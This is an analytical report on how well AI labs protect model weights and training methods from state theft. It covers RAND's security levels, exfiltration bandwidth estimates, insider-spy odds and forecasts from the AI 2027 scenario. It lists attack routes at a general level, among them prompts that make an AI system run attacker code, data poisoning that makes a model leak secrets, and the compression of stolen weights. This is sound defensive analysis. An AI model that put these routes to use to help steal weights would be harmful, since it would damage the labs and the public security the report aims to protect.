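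Some cases from 2025 and 2026 concern rivalry between American companies. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential files about its model Grok before he left for a job at OpenAI. The allegations concern methods and involve no foreign state. In the spring of 2026, source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked, exposing software around the model but not the weights. Lohn told the congressional commission that Chinese readers of the code would surely have noticed a routine for poisoning models that try to copy Claude.

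The biggest transfers in the public record are the distillation campaigns. Lohn says it isn't certain that distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. He also says a Senate bill from April 2026 may be too weak to stop it.

| Case | What got out | Weights or methods? | State involvement shown? | Known effect on a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding), 2022–2023 | Chip designs and cluster software | Partly methods | No; the judge overturned the espionage convictions | None |
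| OpenAI, 2023 | Employees' discussions of new technology | Methods | No | Unknown |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Model files | Weights | No | Small at the frontier |
| xAI, 2025 | Files about Grok (alleged) | Methods | No | Unknown |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code of a product | Partly methods | No | Unknown |
| Distillation, 2024–2026 | Answers from American models | Neither, strictly | Officials allege knowledge, not direction | Probably some, but nobody has measured it |

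### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

No government, court or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though several people believe one has. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) relays a claim by the consultancy Gladstone AI that Chinese human and signals intelligence probably already provide access to model weights and architectures. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Aschenbrenner, said he assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Neither claim comes with a named model, a date or evidence that others could check.

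The lack of a confirmed case is still weak evidence that nothing has happened. China has the means to steal AI secrets. Lohn notes that its hackers took intellectual property from American technology companies as early as 2009, in Operation Aurora. Thefts also take a long time to come to light. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, more than four years after he handed over the bomb's design, and the public learned about Theodore Hall, another spy at Los Alamos, only in the 1990s. If discovery in AI took as long, a theft from 2024 might become public in 2028 or much later. A company that finds an intruder may also say nothing, as OpenAI did for more than a year.

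There is no data on how stolen weights affect a lead, so the claim that they would erase one rests entirely on reasoning about what a stolen model could do. The claim about methods is slightly easier to test, because several leaks have come to light and we can look at how the gap has changed since.

### How large the gap has been since 2024

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Lohn similarly estimated the gap at half a year.

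Other estimates compare different things. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks.

The open-model gap differs from the gap between the two countries, even though Chinese companies now make most of the best open models. If a Chinese developer keeps its strongest model closed, China is closer than its open models suggest. An American company may also narrow the open-model gap by publishing a strong model, without any help from China. The open-model gap can therefore change when a company changes its release policy, even if nobody's abilities have changed.

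All these figures probably understate the American lead in one respect, because they compare models that outsiders can test. American labs use some models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. Chinese labs may do the same, but less is known about that. If the American labs' best internal models were four months ahead of their public ones and Chinese labs held nothing back, an average gap of seven months between public models would mean an actual gap of 11 months.

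### Scoring the forecasts of 2024

Aschenbrenner expected American labs to find a way past the data wall and leak it to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for such a breakthrough. OpenAI released its first, o1, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own in November 2024 and released R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining how it worked. Aschenbrenner was therefore right that an important new method would soon appear and that China would soon have it. China had it seven months after the essay, sooner than he had feared. But he said China would get the method through a leak, and nobody has so far produced evidence of one.

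He also forecast that American labs would by default be years ahead. A gap of seven months, or 11 with a generous allowance for unreleased models, is well short of that, but his forecast assumed that the labs would not immediately leak their secrets, and he expected that they would.

This condition makes the two forecasts hard to refute together, because a large gap would have shown that American methods were far better, while a small one can always count as a sign of leaks. To defend the second forecast, one must therefore show that theft closed the gap and that China would be at least two years behind without it, but the history of R1 suggests otherwise.

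### Why the gap is small

Theft, independent discovery, open publication, distillation and hired staff could each help explain how a rival catches up, and all five could contribute to a single model. Each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Rivals use secret details, even arbitrary ones, before any product reveals them | Plant harmless errors in internal documents and look for them in rivals' work; court cases; defectors |
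| Independent discovery | A trail of earlier attempts, failures and partial results | Dated papers and laboratory records |
| Open publication | Rivals adopt published methods much sooner than unpublished ones | Compare how long each kind takes to spread |
| Distillation | A small gap on models that outsiders can use and a larger one on models they can't | Watch what happens when a lab closes access |
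| Hired staff | A company improves in the areas its new employees know | Compare companies before and after they hire |

DeepSeek's publications are what we would expect if it had made its discoveries independently. The R1 paper describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model on problems whose answers a program could check. This training included no worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1.

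The R1 paper also reports two approaches that failed. One used a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and the other used a search method similar to those in programs that play chess or Go. Both were popular guesses at the time about how o1 worked. A lab that had OpenAI's recipe would have had little reason to try them. DeepSeek chose what to publish and could have invented the failures to hide a theft, but that seems unlikely because it was also publishing its method.

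Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote after the release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He was in a good position to recognise a copy and had no commercial reason to credit a competitor. But his remark covers only some of the core ideas, not everything else that went into DeepSeek's model.

Distillation explains less of this breakthrough than the later accusations might suggest. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so a competitor could not simply train on the full text. Outputs from American models could still have helped indirectly. When *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not included them on purpose. Distillation has probably mattered more for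 later models, given the scale of the traffic Anthropic has reported.

Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public in April 2026, which allows a rough test of whether distillation is the main reason for the small gap. If Chinese labs match a withheld model about as quickly as they matched models they could query, distillation cannot be the main reason. If they take a year or more, it probably was. The test is imperfect because a lab can distil other models in the meantime and may learn something from published descriptions of what the withheld model can do.

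Open publication gave every lab its starting point, including the transformer and the basic idea of training larger and larger models on internet text. It less easily explains why the gap stayed small after American labs stopped publishing. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open models were about a year behind closed ones, compared with four months in 2026. The two estimates use different methods, so the change is only approximate, but Aschenbrenner had expected the gap to grow. Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies began publishing their own methods. R1's method was available to every lab from the day of its release.

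The effect of hiring is harder to assess. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, emailed nearly everyone on Google's Gemini paper offering very senior posts. Wu Yonghui, a prominent Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025, and by the end of that year Tencent had made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Lohn adds that China has used inducements and coercion to bring researchers home, and that it has benefited from American policies that repelled foreign talent.

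DeepSeek doesn't fit this explanation very well. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any American experience. One person can carry an important idea, so these figures don't rule out a transfer, but DeepSeek did not depend on engineers from American labs.

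Theft has the least direct evidence, and other followers have caught up fast enough to show that a rival doesn't need it. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and less than two years later its Grok 3 performed about as well as the leading models. xAI used a very large cluster, published research and experienced staff it had hired openly. A Chinese lab with good engineers and somewhat fewer chips could plausibly end up half a year behind by similar means.

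Independent discovery and published research probably account for most of China's progress up to R1, and distillation has added more since. Theft may have contributed a few months of progress at some point without leaving a public trace. An intelligence service that read a Chinese lab's internal messages could resolve much of the uncertainty by checking whether the lab's engineers knew about o1's training before September 2024. American agencies may already have such evidence, but their public accusations in 2026 were about distillation.

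## How hard weights are to protect

Model weights are easier to guard than most of a lab's other secrets because they are one very large file. A lab can keep the file on a limited number of servers, and a thief has to get it out over a network or on a storage device. This is partly why RAND's 2024 report focuses on weights. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many people at a lab need to know it.

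Few people need access to the weights file, because software can run the model and return its answers without revealing the weights. A lab can therefore let thousands of people use a model while allowing only a few to copy its weights.

Labs have not always used this advantage. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Lisa Thiergart (2025) mentioned that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. RAND rules this out from its second security level upwards. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American labs the option of reaching WSL5.

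### Thirty-eight ways to steal a file

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attacks that could help someone steal weights. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, called a zero-day |
| Stealing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving away a password |
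| Undermining the access system | Hiding a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Going around the main defences | Finding a forgotten, badly protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | Distillation, or prompts that make a system run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
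| Supply chain | Tampering with software or hardware that the lab buys |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing employees, or getting a spy hired |

The experts also estimated how often each class of attacker would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They gave a standard operation by a leading state (OC4) a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with bribery, and a 40 to 60 percent chance of getting its own candidate hired. For a top-priority operation (OC5), they put both chances above 80 percent. They counted an attempt as a success if it gave the attacker a useful step towards the weights, even if it did not obtain the whole file. These figures show why RAND's advice covers staff as well as computers, though a better-protected lab should do better.

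Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If a lab has excellent network security but leaves a second copy of its weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief will take that copy.

### What the higher levels add

WSL1 and WSL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and guarded data centres. WSL3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. It is the first level that changes how researchers work, because even authorised staff can no longer open the weights file.

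RAND suggests several ways for researchers to keep working with the model. They could use software that accepts text and returns answers, once the security team has checked that nobody can extract the weights through it. They could also run any code on a server that limits how much data it returns, for example to one gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, 50 researchers working together would need 20 months to smuggle out a one-terabyte file. A third option is a sealed room where researchers can use the weights freely but can't bring in or take out any storage device. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally would meet none of these conditions, because it gives users full access to the weights.

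WSL4 assumes an attacker who can break almost any software, so it relies on hardware for the most important protections. The network cables themselves can limit how much data leaves. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed-off area that runs nothing but approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but in 2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for everyday use.

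At WSL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where a product needs them. For products, RAND proposes tamper-proof devices that can run a model and fine-tune it but can't output its weights. RAND knew of no such device.

| | WSL3 | WSL4 | WSL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of storage | A few centrally managed locations | Separate systems with a few defined connections | An isolated network or sealed devices |
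| Suggested limit on outgoing data | 1 percent of the file's size a year, for researchers who run their own code | 5 percent a year over all connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
| Guarding | Locked or guarded at all times | No phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Layers of defence that each hold if the others fail | 2 | 4 | 8 |

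RAND wrote in 2024 that WSL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND gave no date for reaching it, but said some of the work at the higher levels might take years.

The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for WSL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's requirements for WSL4 and WSL5 are therefore a compromise between informed opinions, and nobody has publicly tested them against a real state operation.

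### Slowing the file down

RAND's limits on outgoing data rely on the size of the weights file. Suppose a model's weights take up 10 terabytes, or 80 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could send them out in a little over two hours. If the lab capped all traffic leaving the data centre at 10 megabits a second, about as much as two high-definition video streams, the theft would take about 90 days. Under RAND's example limit of 5 percent of the file a year, it would take 20 years.

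A slow theft gives the lab more time to notice, and the thief ends up with an older model. But RAND observes that most intrusions by states and similarly capable attackers go undiscovered for years, so three months may not be long enough. Labs also still have to search people and equipment, because a cap on network traffic can't stop someone from carrying the file out, and 10 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive.

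Traffic limits caused some of the most heated disagreement among RAND's experts. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would disrupt little work, while others said they did little good and would seriously hinder research. Which side is right probably depends on the data centre. A training site can receive huge amounts of data and send out very little, but researchers who study a model's internals often want to take large files out.

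### Why China steals only one model in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues use such a limit to explain why China, after stealing Agent-2, does not steal Agent-3. Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes. OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, which hardly slows its research, and another theft of the same kind would then take more than three months. China could still try a more invasive OC5 operation, but American intelligence agencies inspect the data centres closely and are confident they would at least learn of such a plan in advance.

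Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who commented on the scenario before its release, later wrote that China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. He had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing traffic because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress a model further than he had assumed. The table uses invented sizes and a cap of 10 megabits a second to illustrate the problem.

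| What the thief takes | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The full file, with 16 bits for each weight | 10 terabytes | 93 days |
| The same weights, rounded to 4 bits | 2.5 terabytes | 23 days |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 0.6 terabytes | 6 days |
| A much smaller model distilled from the original | 0.2 terabytes | 2 days |

RAND had already warned about the second and third rows. Models still work fairly well with 4-bit weights, and part of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous without the rest, so RAND advised labs to assume that the useful part of a file is at most a tenth of its size. By that rule, a lab that wants a 10-terabyte model to take 90 days to steal needs a cap of one megabit a second instead of ten. A thief would find the reduction in the last row harder to achieve from inside the lab, because training a smaller model would use many of the lab's own chips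 for some time and somebody might notice.

Greenblatt also thought the forecast had overlooked distillation of the reinforcement learning stage. A thief who already has a good base model may need only a newer model's answers to teach the base model what the newer model learned at that stage. The 32 billion tokens in the earlier distillation example are about 130 gigabytes of text, which the same 10-megabit connection could carry in a little over a day.

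He expected this to make only a moderate difference to the scenario's outcome. By December 2027, OpenBrain manages to keep its methods secret, which is probably harder than preventing this kind of distillation. He was also unsure how much of a future model's ability would come from reinforcement learning and how much from the initial training on text, which is harder to copy this way.

One of the scenario's authors, answering another reader with similar doubts, agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said the decision had been a toss-up. The team settled on a single theft mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make a second one much slower, and because China was by then only two or three months behind, so it would gain little for the extra effort.

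The second reason doesn't depend on the size of the file, but it fits badly with the rest of the scenario. In September 2027, OpenBrain is afraid to pause because it could lose its two-month lead, so China should be willing to go to great lengths to close that gap. Greenblatt's version seems more likely under the scenario's own assumptions, unless the Americans detect the theft while it is happening.

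### Servers that face customers

A lab that sells access to a model has to keep copies of its weights on the clusters that serve customers. Aschenbrenner pointed out that these clusters therefore need the same protection as those used for training. If each copy occupies 38 chips, as in the earlier example, a company that serves customers with 100,000 chips runs about 2,600 copies. These may be spread across several data centres, some of which belong to other companies.

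These clusters have to send data out all day. A hypothetical service that gives 100 million answers a day, each about 3 kilobytes, would send 300 gigabytes a day in text alone. That averages 28 megabits a second, nearly three times the cap in the earlier calculation. A company could divide the traffic among many sites and cap each one separately, but a thief needs only one complete copy from one site.

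The company can instead control what kind of data leaves. RAND recommends limiting how fast each customer can receive answers and watching for large amounts of unreadable output, which might be encoded weights. A patient attacker could encode the weights as ordinary sentences, but this would make the file larger and the theft slower.

RAND's sealed devices would solve the problem more thoroughly if somebody built them in large numbers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at WSL5 could keep running models for customers at all. A model that a lab keeps for its own staff is easier to protect, because fewer sites need a copy and the lab can accept more inconvenience.

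### A forecast and two polls

Dean forecast weight security for both companies in *AI 2027*. For weights, his 95 percent test requires the lab to keep an attacker of the matching class from stealing its newest model in less than two months. By this measure, a lab can become more secure just by training a larger model, because the thief then has to move more data in the same time.

| Date | Size of the newest model | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
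|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 to 2 terabytes | WSL2 | Below WSL1 |
| December 2025 | 4 terabytes | WSL2 | WSL1 |
| December 2026 | 8 terabytes | WSL3 | WSL3 |
| April 2027 | 10 terabytes | WSL3 | WSL4 |
| August 2027 | 8 terabytes | WSL4 | WSL4 |
| December 2027 | 5 terabytes | WSL5 | WSL5 |

Dean placed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in late 2024 because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at each could interact with the weights in their daily work. He thought Google might already be at WSL3. He expected labs to start restricting fast connections in 2026, once their models were good enough at AI research to justify the effort, and the American government to help after the theft of Agent-2. In his forecast, DeepCent gets ahead in security for a while because China has gathered its project at one site and fears American sabotage.

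He based part of the forecast on two polls of security professionals. The first took place at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company" | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will "voluntarily and successfully implement SL5 security" on its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
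| With over $100 billion and top defence priority, the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

In January 2025, Dean asked a group of ten for probabilities. On average, they gave a 41.5 percent chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet the SL5 standard before 2028. If a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027, they thought the government had a 46.9 percent chance of finding out within a month. They gave a 32.8 percent chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a very capable hacking model.

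These groups were small, and people who attend workshops on AI security probably worry about theft more than most. The scenario is still more optimistic than their estimates. Dean raised the first two estimates because he expected AI and the government to move faster than his respondents thought they would, and he assumed that moving from WSL3 to WSL5 would take about 12 months. By the respondents' figures, OpenBrain would more likely than not fail to reach WSL5 in 2027, and the government might not learn of Agent-2's theft until the stolen model had been in use for weeks.

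### Where the labs stand in 2026

No lab publishes a tested rating on RAND's scale, so outsiders can only estimate. In May 2025, Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were finishing WSL2 and moving towards WSL3, that a few might have begun on WSL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, put frontier companies at roughly WSL3, the level Dean predicted for the end of the year. Neither Thiergart's estimate nor the 2026 one comes from an audit or applies Dean's 95 percent test. If the two estimates are right, the labs can expect to keep out most criminals but not a determined state.

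The companies' own documents mostly describe what they intend to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of 12 companies in 2025 and lists protection of model weights as a shared element. These policies typically require stronger security for models above a certain level of capability, but they do not show that the companies have put the measures in place or that the measures work.

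According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic's policy was that a future security standard called ASL-4 would protect weights from theft by states, and no other company stated that aim. Google DeepMind planned only for WSL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. In the article's judgment, none of the companies was on course to have state-proof security by the time their models greatly accelerated AI research. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so the ASL-4 promise is no longer a reliable guide to its plans.

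When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was already using more than 100 security controls, including early limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. The security standard it claimed to meet did not cover attacks by states that single out Anthropic. These claims are self-reported, as are similar ones by other labs, and outsiders can't check how low the limits are or whether they cover every copy of the weights.

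Independent assessments have so far revealed little about how well companies protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, but none of its 37 indicators specifically covers weight security. It found that company safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Anthropic had committed to third-party audits, which could eventually show how well it protects its models if they cover security and the results are published.

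In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Access to a model does not include access to its weights, so this was a much smaller loss than a theft of the weights. But Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, and the weak point was an outside company, which RAND's list treats as part of the supply chain.

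Several groups are working towards WSL5. In May 2025, Thiergart's task force aimed to make it an option for American labs within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard designed to be practical for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach the same level, so he presumably still thinks that companies won't get there without the government.

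Attackers' tools are improving. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. RAND gave WSL3 only two independent layers of defence because it expected attackers at that level to know of such flaws only occasionally. A criminal group with a model like Mythos could know of many, so a lab that met the WSL3 requirements in 2024 might no longer be safe from it. Labs usually get these models months before anyone else, and can use them to find and repair their own flaws first.

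## How hard methods are to protect

Defences for model weights rely on the weights being a very large file that few people need to open. A method may be only a few sentences long, and the people who use it remember it when they leave work. Capping outbound traffic at 10 megabits a second would delay the theft of a 10-terabyte model by about three months, but a page of notes would get through in about two thousandths of a second.

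Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their guide to protecting methods in July 2026, drawing on 20 experts. Ten of them met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Most of the 20 worked in security. Three specialised in human intelligence, the branch of spying that works through people, and only one in AI research. The group therefore knew a lot about how spies work but had less experience with how security measures affect research.

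### What the experts feared most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones exploit what people say, show or remember.

| New attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | A stranger steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret |
| Former employees | Someone who has left shares what they know or took with them |
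| Surveillance from outside | A spy films a screen through a window, or listens with a directional microphone |
| Surveillance from inside | A spy hides a camera or microphone in a meeting room |
| Shoulder surfing | Someone nearby reads a screen |
| Data poisoning | An attacker plants training data that later makes a model leak secrets |

Some ways to steal secrets are old and simple. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who walked around looking at screens and desks obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

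The workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the greatest threat. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and listening to employees who say too much at a conference or a party. AI researchers are good targets because they are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A former employee may not realise that something they remember is secret.

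The experts thought several attacks were feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. These include using exposed passwords, finding badly configured systems, tricking employees and tampering with open-source software. Such attacks work mainly because defenders make mistakes. In April 2025, Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important methods from a leading American lab.

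The ratings are less precise than the success rates in RAND's report on weights. Each expert judged only whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score means many experts thought the attack could work, not that it usually would. Readers can't check the ranking in detail because the appendix that is supposed to contain the full scores is about compartmentalization instead.

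### Five levels of protection

The five insight security levels are cumulative, so a lab at ISL3 also needs everything in ISL1 and ISL2. The table lists a few measures that each level adds.

| Level | Examples of new measures | Effect on a researcher's day |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important computers; test models kept off the public internet | Hardly any |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; approved browser extensions only; formal exit procedures | Has to ask before seeing another team's work |
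| ISL3 | Compartments with codenames; no personal devices or USB drives for research; software that flags unusual behaviour | Labels documents, clears the desk and undergoes spot checks |
| ISL4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive files; research systems cut off from the internet; reviews of publications and foreign travel | Leaves the phone outside, can't use a cloud-based coding assistant and may have bags searched on the way out |
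| ISL5 | Government-level vetting; no one works in two of the most sensitive compartments; separate suppliers for different compartments | Can't work remotely or discuss methods outside secure rooms, and may have to live on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many labs may already meet the first two levels, since these are largely good practice. They compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. At this level, a lab watches its own staff closely, because one knowledgeable employee can be enough for a thief. The lab also occasionally takes some computers apart to look for hidden radios or devices that record keystrokes.

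ISL4 and ISL5 would change what it is like to work at a lab. At ISL4, staff must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and people in powerful roles must take holidays so that a colleague who fills in can notice anything odd. The lab also uses canary traps, giving teams slightly different versions of the same secret. The differences must be harmless so that they don't mislead honest colleagues. If a training recipe turns up at a rival company with one of these changes in it, the lab knows which team received that version.

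The higher levels include shielded buildings, security clearances and separate suppliers. These can take years to arrange, and some of this probably requires the government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise labs that might need such protection to start planning before they are sure.

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the importance of vetting and monitoring staff, but they disagreed about physical measures. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against a state.

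They also argued about productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would slow research, but they differed on whether a particular lab's methods were valuable enough to justify the slowdown. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how large the slowdown would be, and a group with one AI researcher was not well placed to do so.

### Dr. Chen's question

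Compartmentalization means dividing knowledge so that each person or system has only the part it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of protecting methods, because a lab can't put all its methods on one guarded server. A thief who gets into one compartment learns only part of what the lab knows, and fewer employees know everything. A lab might separate its model designs from its ways of processing data, or its current methods from its plans.

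They illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. Another team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. She needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data so she can decide which data to collect next.

How an employee gets an answer about another team's recipe depends on the level of security. With almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the employee saves it on her laptop. At ISL1, she looks it up in the other team's files, which any employee can open. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe.

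At ISL3, the two teams work in compartments called ALPINE and SUMMIT. When a SUMMIT researcher asks ALPINE for a summary, an ALPINE researcher writes it, the compartment's owner approves it, and a monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her question goes through an administrative office, and the answer arrives on a storage device that two people hand over at a fixed place.

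This works well for Dr. Chen because she knows exactly what to ask, but researchers often don't. They get ideas from reading something they weren't looking for, or notice that a problem in their own work resembles one that another team has solved. A summary contains only what its author thought would matter to the reader. If the answer raises a second question, which is normal in research, Dr. Chen has to repeat the whole procedure.

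AI research is also hard to divide into compartments. The best recipe depends on the data, the data depends on what the model is for, and both depend on what the chips can handle. A single training run combines all of these, and when it fails, the people who fix it may need to look at everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the ISL5 rule against working in several compartments is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

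The atomic bomb project faced the same problem. General Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own work required, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, persuaded him to let scientists there discuss the bomb fairly freely because they would solve problems faster. This openness helped them build the bomb, but it also helped one of them, Klaus Fuchs, describe it to the Soviet Union.

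### A kilobyte a month

The ISL scale describes measures, but it doesn't define how much a lab may lose before its protection has failed. Dean defines this limit for his secrets security levels. It applies to the most useful 10 kilobytes (roughly 1,700 words of plain text) of everything secret that a lab has learned in the past month. The lab fails if an attacker gets more than 1 kilobyte of that, or about 170 words. As with weights, it needs a 95 percent chance of preventing this.

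Most people could read 170 words aloud in little more than a minute. Dean compares this kilobyte of text with the 2 terabytes a month that a thief might need to move to steal a model, and writes that stealing methods requires about a million times less bandwidth. He understates his case, because 2 terabytes is about two billion times larger than a kilobyte.

Even so, stealing methods isn't two billion times easier, because the thief has to find them first. Someone who wants the weights knows which file to take, but the best 170 words of the month are scattered among many thousands of pages of code, messages and failed ideas. An experienced researcher inside the lab can pick them out. A cleaner with a USB stick can't, and has to copy much more for somebody else to sort through.

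Dean's test has two weaknesses. Nobody can reliably rank a month's discoveries at the end of that month, because it often takes longer to learn which ones work. The test also covers only recent discoveries, so a lab could meet its literal terms even if all the lab's methods leaked once they were a month old. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival with month-old methods needs only about 10 percent more compute to match the lab, so the lab would have lost nearly all the advantage of secrecy.

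The two scales are hard to combine. Dean defines success, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures, but neither can show which measures would achieve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn against using their list as a standard that a lab can simply comply with.

The table gives Dean's forecast for the two fictional companies. He counts people as having access if their employer authorises them to see more than a tenth of the month's most important information. They count as compromised if they are spies or if the other side has pressured them into leaking.

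| Date | OpenBrain's level | OpenBrain staff with access | Of these, compromised | DeepCent's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SSL1 | 1,000 | 5 | Below SSL1 |
| December 2025 | SSL2 | 1,500 | 10 | Below SSL1 |
| December 2026 | SSL2 | 2,000 | 20 | SSL1 |
| April 2027 | SSL3 | 300 | 3 | SSL2 |
| August 2027 | SSL3 | 200 | 1 | SSL4 |
| December 2027 | SSL5 | 100 | 0 | SSL4 |

OpenBrain protects its methods less well than its weights for most of this period, and it does little to secure the methods until China has stolen Agent-2. DeepCent sees no reason for secrecy while it is behind, because it has little to hide and benefits when Chinese companies share ideas. Once it has the stolen model, it separates and watches its staff so strictly that it briefly protects its methods better than OpenBrain does.

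The last row contradicts the forecast's text, which says that OpenBrain reaches SSL5 only in 2028, after another three to six months of work. The later date fits better with the rest of his reasoning. He considers SSL5 almost impossible while even one spy has access, and he expects it to require extreme measures, such as moving researchers to isolated sites. If the 2028 date is right, a top-priority Chinese operation could still steal OpenBrain's methods throughout 2027.

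### The odds of a spy

Dean starts from the assumption that about 0.5 percent of the American company's staff with access are compromised. He says this roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. From there, anyone can work out the chance that a group contains at least one spy. If each person is compromised with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance for a group of *n* people is:

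chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table illustrates this formula for several group sizes, with a lower and a higher rate added for comparison. Dean's own rate peaks at 1 percent in 2026.

| People with access | 0.1 percent compromised | 0.5 percent compromised | 1 percent compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
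| 24 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

A lab that shares its methods with 1,000 people should therefore assume that it has a spy. Reducing the group to 200 would still leave the odds in the attacker's favour. Even if insiders were the only danger, Dean's test would require the lab to keep the risk of a spy below 5 percent. At a rate of 0.5 percent, no more than ten people could then have access. If vetting lowered the rate to 0.1 percent, the limit would be about 50.

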